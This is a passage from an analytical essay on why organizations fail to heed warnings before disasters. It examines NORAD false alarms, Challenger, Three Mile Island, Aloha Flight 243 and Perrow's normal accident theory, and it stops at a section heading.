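Operators of the American missile warning system had constant practice with doubtful signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. Two of the four were false alarms from NORAD's own computers.

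On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display. Ten interceptors and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers judged the alarm false within about six minutes.

The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the line test, a safeguard, had produced the false signal, as the bomber over Thule might have done.

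Officers at all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

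Ambiguity hampered both investigations, and would have done so even if everyone involved had been honest and competent. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that nobody could reproduce the November failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The press had already reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, a study of the 1994 sinking of the ferry *Estonia*, distinguishes between lessons that help people predict and control events and lessons that are merely public, stable and shared. The wrong-tape explanation was a lesson of the second kind. The evidence for the faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, was better, but the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again. The chip also does not obviously explain why one command post's display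 had briefly shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

Politics affected what officials said about the alarms. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the November alarm, the administration replied that the complaint was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, privately thought that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and worried about complacency, according to the National Security Archive. A White House aide forwarded Brown's explanation to Carter (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). In it, Brown said that new rules for connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. He also found the episode reassuring overall, because people had caught the error.

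Test data entered the system as real data twice more within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as a real one on 5 March. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognized both errors immediately, partly because they were supervising the tests closely, so the new caution helped. But the organization had fixed only one of the ways this error could happen. The National Security Archive notes that by June Brown was telling Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that they must be prepared for another false alert. People with nothing to defend would probably have reached that view sooner, so politics is the obstacle closest to the incentive explanation.

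Warnings can go unrecorded even when nobody is trying to hide them. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. An organization that has no category for an event will not count it, however good its members' motives are, but someone who notices the gap can easily close it.

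Official secrecy kept the May event from the public until 2012. A less obvious kind of secrecy did more to confuse the officers on duty, because NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to the other command posts. Zegart (2011), in *Implementing Change*, uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for the way specialization makes it hard for one part of an organization to understand another, which can happen even when everyone means well and knows their own job thoroughly. Several Air Force commands also shared management of the warning system. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this split contributed to the alarms, though a single manager might have noticed the missing display.

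Sagan's obstacles evidently delay and narrow learning, but they don't always prevent it. The organization still learned a good deal. No interceptors took off in June. NORAD changed the format of its test message, added the missing display and built a separate site for tests. The Joint Chiefs ordered that no forces move in response to computer-generated warnings unless the sensors confirmed them, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive. Bruce Blair, the specialist on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980 without setting off alerts.

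Sources disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a night-time call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, and the hour of that alarm better matches a call at night.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that most disasters have an incubation period, often of many years. During this time, events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate, and nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, credits Turner with starting the study of disasters as long processes.

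One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger from slurry tipped behind the school. The coal industry associated danger with work underground and paid little attention to outsiders who worried about the waste heaps.

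Turner's account is close to the ignorance explanation. If the people with the power to stop the tipping had understood what the council's engineer feared, the incubation period could have ended in 1963. But the Coal Board had already received his warning by mail, so more research would not have helped. Even with good intentions, the Board needed a way to recognize warnings from outsiders about hazards it was not used to considering.

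### Challenger

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) rejects the familiar story that NASA's managers knew the O-rings might fail in the cold and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began her research with a similar view and abandoned it after years in the archives.

The records showed that engineers gradually changed what they considered normal. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. When an early flight came back with slight erosion, engineers treated it as an anomaly, studied it and concluded that the joint had enough margin and a second ring as backup. Erosion then appeared again, sometimes worse than before, and each safe return made it seem more ordinary. As Roberto and two colleagues put it, the unexpected became the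 expected and then the accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as ordinary because no disaster has followed.

Vaughan had several reasons for rejecting the idea that managers knowingly gambled on the launch. Actions that looked like rule-breaking to outsiders, such as the waivers that let the shuttle fly with a known problem, followed NASA's own procedures. Losing a shuttle would have hurt the programme and the managers' careers far more than a delay, and the same managers had postponed launches for safety before. The engineers who opposed the launch the night before had themselves approved earlier flights with eroded O-rings.

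Vaughan also disagreed with those who blamed groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close-knit group. The teleconference on the eve of the launch involved 34 people, some of whom did not know one another. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in such cold, but they could not produce the numerical proof expected in NASA's culture, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them.

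Better proof was within reach. The presidential commission on the accident pointed out that the participants had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, among which temperature did not seem to matter. Including the undamaged flights changes the picture:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about one in 300. This is not conclusive, because temperature was only one of many factors an analyst might have checked afterwards. But the launch morning was forecast to be much colder than any earlier flight, and the table would have been a strong reason to wait.

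Normalization does not require bad motives. Challenger is a weaker example of it happening among well-informed people, since a simple table of the data might have changed the launch decision. Production pressure was also present. In Vaughan's account, years of tight budgets and schedules had shaped what people at NASA regarded as good engineering, so they felt the pressure without consciously trading safety for speed.

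NASA had unusually good reason to remember the *Challenger* disaster, yet it repeated the mistake behind it. In 2003, seventeen years later, it lost *Columbia* after foam from the fuel tank punctured the wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and the investigators, who worked with Vaughan, found that managers had come to accept it much as their predecessors had accepted O-ring erosion.

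### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The skies were clear, and an American radar plane was supervising the area. Scott Snook, an organizational scholar and former Army officer, found no single failure that could explain the shootdown.

The operation's commanders had written detailed rules for aircraft in the no-fly zone, and over nearly three years each group had adapted them to its own work. The helicopters used a different identification code and radio frequency from the fighters, and routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it for enemy aircraft. The radar plane's crew had come to regard helicopters as someone else's responsibility. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

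Drift did no harm as long as the groups rarely depended on one another. When the fighters met the helicopters, each group acted on its own habits while assuming the others were following the rules. Snook concluded that a system can be loosely coupled most of the time and become tightly coupled in an unusual moment. This usefully corrects Perrow's chart, which gives each system one fixed position.

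NASA's engineers saw the eroded rings and explained them away. In Iraq there were few such warning signs, because the local habits worked well every day, and they could easily persist among conscientious people who knew their own jobs. Someone who knew every group's habits would have seen the danger, but nobody knew them all. Stricter discipline is not an obvious remedy, because it could limit the freedom to adapt that the Berkeley researchers admired on aircraft carriers.

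Turner, Vaughan and Snook started from disasters and worked backwards, so Perrow's complaint that investigators never visit plants without accidents also applies to them. Experiments can at least test whether people draw the wrong lesson from a near miss.

### Near misses in the laboratory

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. In the first study, participants rated the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed.

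A second set of studies examined how near misses affect people's decisions. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose between driving through a dust storm and waiting. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, everyone saw the same data on the chance of failure, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to drive through the storm. Its members could usually repeat the odds correctly, but the danger felt smaller to them.

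A safe outcome justifies some reassurance, but less than people tend to feel. An engineer might think it equally likely that eroded O-rings destroy one shuttle in ten or one in 100, an average risk of 5.5 per cent per flight. After seven flights with erosion and no loss, that average should fall only to about 4 per cent. Participants in the rover study had even less reason to lower their estimates, because they already knew the failure rate.

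How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risk when a near miss looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more care when it looked like one that almost did. For example, a tree that falls just short of the house might suggest that the house is safe, while a tree that crushes the car outside is less reassuring.

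Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss involving floods or hurricanes. The evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed them and Hurricane Fran approached two months later. The researchers expected residents to be less willing to evacuate the second time, but did not find that they were.

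The experiments are the clearest evidence that well-informed people with good motives can fail to heed warnings. Participants knew the odds and had no career to protect or schedule to meet. They also had no crew to lose, so the results may overstate how casually real managers treat a close call. The bias can be at least partly corrected. In three later studies, messages that stressed accountability, caution or the project's importance made MBA students and NASA staff judge near misses more critically.

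### Do industries learn from accidents?

Airlines provide the best statistics because they report both accidents and smaller incidents. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) followed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline's accident record with its own earlier experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear sign of danger. The airlines had a great deal to lose, yet the pattern closely matches the laboratory results.

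Learning also depends on how hard people look for a cause. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had a variety of causes later had fewer accidents than those whose mishaps had similar causes. This is probably because an airline with similar mishaps can settle on a simple answer such as pilot error, while one with varied mishaps has to investigate more deeply. The benefit appeared mainly in specialized airlines. Larger and more diverse ones may have found it harder to pass lessons between their parts.

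*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found a similar preference for dramatic lessons among organizations that launch satellites, which learned more from failures than from successes and remembered the lessons of failure for longer. This is a problem for industries where failures are unacceptable, such as nuclear power. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences concludes that the nuclear industry has learned only "spottily", especially across national borders.

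These are correlations, and some of the improvement may come from outside pressure, because an airline that has just had a crash gets more attention from regulators, insurers and passengers. Still, they contradict the most pessimistic view of organizational learning. Companies that run complex, hazardous systems do learn from accidents, including other companies' accidents, and mostly fail to learn from the warnings that are easiest to overlook.

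### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best counterexample to Sagan's obstacles to learning began with a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood the chart and the controller's clearance, descended too early, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

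The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes an incident to NASA, whose analysts may call back with questions. They then remove all identifying details, add the report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

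The design addresses three of the four obstacles. Immunity reduces the fear of blame, a simple form makes reporting routine, and the public database spreads the lesson beyond one airline. People have sent in more than two million reports. American airlines became much safer over the same decades, but cockpit warning systems, training and engines improved too, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often a given problem occurs.

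Ambiguity is harder to remove. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) models learning as a continuous cycle in which reporting is only one step, and someone still has to decide which of the thousands of reports matter. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined data the FAA already had for October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. There were 85 close calls, more than two a month, in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

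## Whether the third cause is really ignorance

Someone who recognizes only two causes of disaster, ignorance and incentives, has a short argument against Perrow:

1. A system accident is an interaction of failures that nobody anticipated.
2. If nobody anticipated the interaction, nobody knew about it.
3. If nobody knew about it, ignorance caused the accident.

If the argument works, normal accident theory only describes one way of being ignorant, and the cure is to find out more.

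The first premise follows from Perrow's definition, though his wording varies. He calls the interaction "unanticipated" in his 1984 book, while *Accidents, Normal* describes failures that interact in ways that "could not be anticipated". Many interactions fit only the first wording, because people could have anticipated them but never looked for them.

The second premise is doubtful. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to see a checkmate five moves away, yet most players will miss it. "Nobody" is also a strong word, since an engineer in one company may have anticipated an accident that surprised the operators in another.

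The third premise is true only if ignorance means any lack of foreknowledge. A driver killed by a falling rock did not know when the rock would fall, but few people would say the driver died of ignorance. Ignorance in this sense explains every unintended event, so citing it adds nothing to our understanding of a particular one. The counterfactual test for ignorance avoids this problem by counting people as ignorant only of what they could have learned beforehand with the time and methods they had.

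The argument therefore depends on what kind of knowledge was missing, and there are at least three possibilities.

Sometimes people could have found the missing fact with reasonable effort. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a German company that altered a common bacterium in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol and a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. Early safety tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then added the sludge, with the live bacteria in it, to ordinary soil where wheat was growing, and the wheat died within two weeks. Finding this out took little more than living soil and a short wait, though people still argue about how close the bacterium came to release.

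Sometimes somebody knows the fact, but the people who need it do not. The council engineer who wrote to the Coal Board about the waste heap at Aberfan is an example.

Sometimes nobody could have picked out the relevant fact beforehand. The officers of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* may well have known that warm oil flows and that its vapour explodes, but they had no reason to single out the path from a scraped tank to the engine room among thousands of other paths through the ship.

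Several people described the most dangerous part of the Three Mile Island accident more than a year before it happened. Perrow, however, presents the accident as one that nobody could have identified in advance.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like those at Three Mile Island. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure in the reactor fell. The operators responded by cutting back the injection of cooling water, as the Three Mile Island operators would eighteen months later. They did no serious damage, because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they blocked the leak after about 20 minutes.

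Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. On his return he gave a seminar on the operators' mistake and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. In Perrow's account, Kelley's superior, Dunn, then circulated his own memo, and the only engineer who replied had misunderstood it. The warning next went to the customer service division, which took an interest in anything that might interrupt a plant's operation. Karrasch received it there and said he had given it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. The training department meanwhile assured the engineers that operators already had instructions not to cut back injection during a leak, although the operators at Davis-Besse had just cut it back.

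Months later, a colleague named Walters asked Karrasch about the memo at the water cooler. Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. Walters could not tell whether Karrasch meant that the pressurizer would not fill up or that the core would stay covered, and did not pursue it. Yet the engineers had been clear about the danger. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes an internal memo, written more than a year before the accident, saying that the Davis-Besse incident could have uncovered the core at full power, which the writer thought "quite possible, perhaps probable".

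An engineer named Michelson reached the same conclusion by analysis while working for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. His report described how a leak could raise the level in the pressurizer, leading operators to cut back injection for fear of filling it and so damage the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the report in November 1977, replied that it understood the problem, told no one else, and apparently lost the report in its files. Babcock & Wilcox received a copy in April 1978 and took nine months to answer that it had already considered these matters. An official at the regulator had also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, but nobody told the plants.

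The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection of cooling water. It found that they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, a far deeper cut than Perrow's figure of about half. Giving them one instruction, which engineers at the manufacturer had already written down, could have prevented the accident without any change to the plant, the staff or their rewards, so the accident counts as a case of ignorance under the counterfactual test.

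These documents also contradict *Accidents, Normal*, in which Perrow writes that designers had not imagined that steam in the reactor could produce misleading information. By 1978 engineers had described the misleading reading and how operators would probably respond, even if they had not worked out every detail.

### Hopkins and Perrow on the warnings

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense. He thinks management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain it, as they explain many other disasters. Hopkins had already argued that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, and if he is right about Three Mile Island, the theory also loses its best-known example. He adds that the theory is motivated by a wish to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that a management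 explanation does this equally well.

Perrow had answered much the same argument twenty years earlier, because the President's Commission had also blamed a failure of communication. He called this diagnosis "the phlogiston of organizational problems", after the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain why things burn. Karrasch had told the Commission that communication had not failed, and that the memo had a low priority, behind work that new federal safety standards required of his office. Perrow thought Karrasch was right, that everyone at the company had done what they were supposed to do, and that the priority looked wrong only afterwards.

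Warnings always outnumber accidents. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. Perrow argues that if every plant, laboratory and manufacturer had shared everything it knew, the important signals would have been lost among the rest. After an accident, investigators assume that there must have been warnings and search until they find something that will pass for one. He concludes that the warnings of a normal accident are "socially constructed".

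The volume of reports is a difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one than Perrow suggests. One person could read 2,000 reports in about a year of work, at an hour each. Comparing them is harder, because 2,000 reports make almost two million pairs, and some dangers show up only as a pattern across several reports. The relief valve, for instance, had failed at least 11 times at other plants.

But Kelley and Michelson had each singled out the same danger before the accident, Kelley from an actual incident and Michelson from analysis, so the company could have recognized the importance of Kelley's warning without hindsight. Perrow's reply would work if engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had been sending up hundreds of equally serious memos that came to nothing. Karrasch named several competing priorities, but nobody seems to have counted warnings of this quality. The company could have acted on all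 of them if there were ten a year, but not if there were a thousand.

Perrow's stronger argument is that the experts disagreed. Some at Babcock & Wilcox held up the memo for months because they feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. Better communication would have told the operators that some engineers feared one danger and some the other, which would have been little help in an emergency. Even after the accident, the company's new instructions proved dangerous at another plant. Operators would also have had to remember the warning for years and realize that they were in the kind of accident it described. The training department at Three Mile Island gave only one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants, so a memo could easily have been forgotten there too.

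On balance, Hopkins has the better explanation of this accident. Experts disagreed about the remedy, but they had already described the dangerous interaction. The federal Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had also found that small leaks were much more probable than the large ones the regulator concentrated on, and could do as much harm. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that, by the study's figures, an accident of this general kind should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. Nobody had foreseen the exact set of coincidences, such as the closed emergency valves and the tag over their indicator light, but those seem to have mattered less.

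However, Hopkins's explanation does not reduce the accident to ignorance in the ordinary sense, because more research would have added little to what Kelley and Michelson already knew. If the problem was that knowledge was not passed between offices, the cause lies in how the manufacturer, the regulator and the utilities were arranged. This explanation is structural, like Perrow's, but it concerns the organizations around the plant rather than the pipes and valves inside it. Giving the operators the missing fact would have prevented this accident, but the next important fact might not have reached them either, for the same reason.

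### Can anyone foresee a normal accident?

Even if Three Mile Island was foreseeable, other system accidents might not be. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010), a sociologist who studies technology, argues that nearly all disaster research shares Barry Turner's assumption that every disaster gives off warnings people could in principle have recognized. The researcher's job is then to find out why people missed them. Downer thinks normal accident theory is the main exception.

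In a normal accident, each contributing failure is of a kind that happens all the time in a plant that is working well. Valves stick, and tags cover indicator lights. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. If such failures lead to disaster once in a billion times, they give no noticeable warning, so nobody has missed or ignored one. Downer concludes that normal accidents are impossible to predict in principle as well as in practice.

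"In principle" is too strong, because the designers of a plant know its parts and most of the relevant physics. The result of a given combination of failures therefore often follows from what they already know, as a checkmate follows from the rules of chess. The difficulty is that there are too many combinations to check by hand. Three Mile Island involved four failures, and a plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion sets of four. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about 345,000 working years. Computers are much faster, and AI may be able to search further still, so the number of combinations that can be checked is not fixed.

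The practical limit is still enough to defeat the argument that the third cause is really ignorance. If learning a fact would have taken hundreds of thousands of years of work, people could not have learned it with the time and methods they had.

Downer treats Three Mile Island as a model normal accident. He supposes that the same plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating it, because a system with so many possible coincidences is likely to have some accident but unlikely to have the same one twice. The Davis-Besse incident counts against this claim, because the harmful part of the sequence occurred at both plants within eighteen months. Downer thinks Perrow was wrong to count the DC-10 airliner's cargo doors, which blew open repeatedly, as normal accidents, since a single latch was at fault. The recurrence of the Three Mile Island sequence is also a reason to doubt that Three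 Mile Island was a normal accident.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer accepts that normal accidents cannot be foreseen, and adds another group of unforeseeable accidents that Perrow's theory leaves out. These are epistemic accidents, which are caused by well-founded engineering beliefs that turn out to be false. Downer's example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was at 24,000 feet on a short flight between two Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot strip of the fuselage tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, disappeared through the hole, and first-class passengers sat strapped to their seats in the open air. The pilots landed at the nearest airport. Everyone but Lansing survived, 65 of them with injuries.

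Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the panel would flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. To test this, engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, which flapped open as they expected. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks.

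Unlike the test fuselage, the aircraft in Hawaii dated from 1969, flew in warm, salty air, and had glue between its aluminium sheets that had not bonded properly. Salt water crept into the gaps, corroded the metal and put stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. The cracks along one row of rivets suddenly joined into a crack longer than the straps could stop, without any single crack having to grow that long by itself. Engineers had known that such cracks occurred, but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

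Downer attributes failures like this to what philosophers call the problem of relevance. An unlimited number of things might affect the result of a test, and the people running it can reproduce only those they think of. They rely on theories to choose which things to reproduce, but they can check those theories only with more tests, which have the same weakness.

The Flight 243 accident may have been foreseeable. The industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that made the skin crack, so Boeing could have tested a badly bonded fuselage in salt air. The official investigators blamed deficient maintenance by the airline, which protested that it had met every federal requirement. Downer would reply that salt and glue look like obvious things to test only because everyone now knows what happened. He also says his argument does not depend on this case. If some accidents come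 from false beliefs, and even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain, then some accidents must come from beliefs that people had good reason to hold. This is hard to dispute, but it does not show how common such accidents are.

### How epistemic accidents differ from normal ones

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
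| Can anyone foresee them? | No | No |
| Where are they most likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will the same one happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until someone finds the cause |
| Do they challenge engineers' theories? | Rarely | Yes |
| Can engineers learn from them? | Very little | A great deal |

The Comet, an early British jet airliner, illustrates the point about recurrence. In 1954 one broke up over the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Four months later another did the same. Stress at the corners of the square windows had caused cracks, and aircraft have had oval windows ever since. By contrast, nobody at Three Mile Island learned anything new about valves when one stuck.

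Epistemic accidents involve ignorance in the everyday sense, because the engineers believed something false, but no reasonable effort beforehand would have corrected the belief. They also give little support to Perrow's claim that structure causes accidents. A sheet of aluminium is neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, and the roof of a much simpler machine could have failed for the same reason.

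A belief can also change category over time. Downer suggests that the Fukushima meltdowns were partly epistemic, because engineers designed the plant's flood defences using the best seismology then available. He concedes in a footnote that the case is weaker if operators should have kept up with the science. TEPCO later admitted ignoring warnings about tsunamis, so by 2011 an honest mistake had probably become a failure to act on known facts. His suggestion that the *Challenger* disaster might also qualify is less convincing, because NASA's own flight records linked the cold to O-ring damage.

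Anyone facing blame for an accident has an interest in calling it epistemic. Downer accepts that people may use the idea this way and offers no simple rule for telling honest cases from excuses. A reasonable start would be to ask whether anyone had raised the problem beforehand and how hard it would have been to check.

### Why jetliners are so safe

Modern airliners crash far less often than they should if even the best tests can mislead. Downer (2024) takes up this puzzle in *Rational Accidents* and argues that tests and models alone should not be able to establish such reliability. He now uses "rational accident" for what he earlier called an epistemic accident. The beliefs behind such an accident are rational, but it is also rational to expect that some of them will prove false.

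The difficulty grows with the reliability engineers want. A system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours has to cope with whatever might happen in 10,000 hours. To do ten times better, engineers must also allow for conditions that are ten times rarer and so less likely to have been thought of. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls this the "march of nines", from 99.99 per cent to 99.999 and onwards. The accident record implies that the critical systems of jetliners go more than a billion hours between failures. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

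Manufacturers instead made aircraft reliable by learning from failures. They tested everything they realistically could, then spent decades investigating crashes and close calls to find what the tests had missed. This worked because they kept their designs much the same, so lessons from one generation of aircraft still applied to the next. For example, they were slow to replace aluminium with lighter composite materials because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium behaves. Downer stresses that such choices are expensive and that managers find them hard to justify with numbers.

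A door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, apparently because it lacked crucial bolts. Downer was struck by how ordinary the mistake was. Everyone in the industry knows that bolts need fastening, so the mistake didn't result from uncertainty about tests or models. He took it as a sign that Boeing's priorities had shifted.

The aviation method needs a great many flights and a society willing to learn from crashes, and nuclear power has no equivalent of either. American plants had run for 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, or about 3.5 million hours, so a fault that appears once in a billion hours would almost certainly not have appeared. Reactors also differ more from one another than jetliners do, and Downer puts the possible cost of one accident at over a trillion dollars. Downer concludes that the safety of jetliners is a reason to doubt similar safety claims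 about other technologies, which have not been through the same process.

This may be too pessimistic about near misses. The Davis-Besse incident did no serious damage, yet Kelley learned from it nearly everything that the industry later learned from Three Mile Island.

### Lifeboats

Downer and Perrow both infer that if nobody could foresee an accident, nobody could prevent it. Dulac and colleagues reject that inference because safeguards can work against causes nobody foresaw, as lifeboats do whatever sinks the ship.

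Engineers using this method start with a state they must avoid, such as a reactor core without water, and look for ways to rule it out or limit the damage, rather than listing failures and asking where each might lead. One measure can then prevent a whole class of accidents, including those nobody has imagined. The steam generators at Three Mile Island boiled dry faster than other firms' did. Slower ones would have given the operators more time whatever had gone wrong, and a designer could have seen the value of that time without imagining a tag hanging over a light.

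The seat belts on Flight 243 kept passengers in the aircraft when the roof came off, even though nobody had expected it to. They would have worked equally well if a bomb had torn the hole.

But the straps in the fuselage were like lifeboats too, because Boeing meant them to contain a tear whatever caused it. They failed because engineers had underestimated how large a tear could suddenly become. People can design such safeguards without foreseeing the cause of an accident, but they still need to know roughly what the harm will look like. This is easier than predicting a sequence of four failures, but it cannot guarantee safety, especially in a new technology whose worst outcomes nobody has seen.

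The objection also makes the argument from ignorance less interesting. The designers already knew how to build a slower reactor. If that or a better gauge would have prevented the accident, then not knowing the exact sequence of events was only one of several necessary conditions for it.

### What better information could cure

Research can cure ignorance of facts that are easy to find, such as the effect of a bacterium on wheat in living soil. When an organization has the knowledge but it hasn't reached the people who need it, it helps more to give someone the job of passing on warnings and the authority to insist on an answer. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent the engineers' memo to every plant with the equipment, so the effort of sending it had never been the obstacle. Even with better channels, people would still have to decide which warnings to believe when experts disagree.

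Well-founded false beliefs are harder to correct. Engineers can stay close to designs they understand and learn quickly from the first failure, but that failure may hurt someone. They can guard against combinations of small faults by checking more of the possible combinations or, as Perrow recommends, by building systems with fewer of them.

Someone who wants to reduce everything to ignorance can still reasonably reply that a system accident needs several failures at once, so knowing about any one of them in time would usually have prevented it. Even the crew of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have been safe if all the charts had shown the wreck in the right place. For every system accident, there was probably some fact that people could have used to prevent it, and often somebody knew that fact.

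But there may be no manageable set of facts that would prevent all of them. Even with a perfect chart of the Mississippi, the crew could have scraped a different obstacle the following year. In a complex, tightly coupled system, correcting one fault leaves a vast number of other possible combinations of faults, and which correction mattered most is clear only in hindsight. Ignorance can therefore explain each accident, while the structure of the system explains why accidents keep happening. How much this matters depends on how many of the remaining combinations are dangerous, which nobody has measured for any real plant.

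## Whether the third cause is really incentives

Incentives might account for Perrow's third cause even if ignorance cannot. On this view, complex and tightly coupled systems exist because somebody profits from them while other people bear the risk. Perrow supplied much of the evidence. When he looked at the best-known disasters since his 1984 book, he kept finding people who had ignored warnings or gained by taking risks.

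### Seven disasters and no normal accidents

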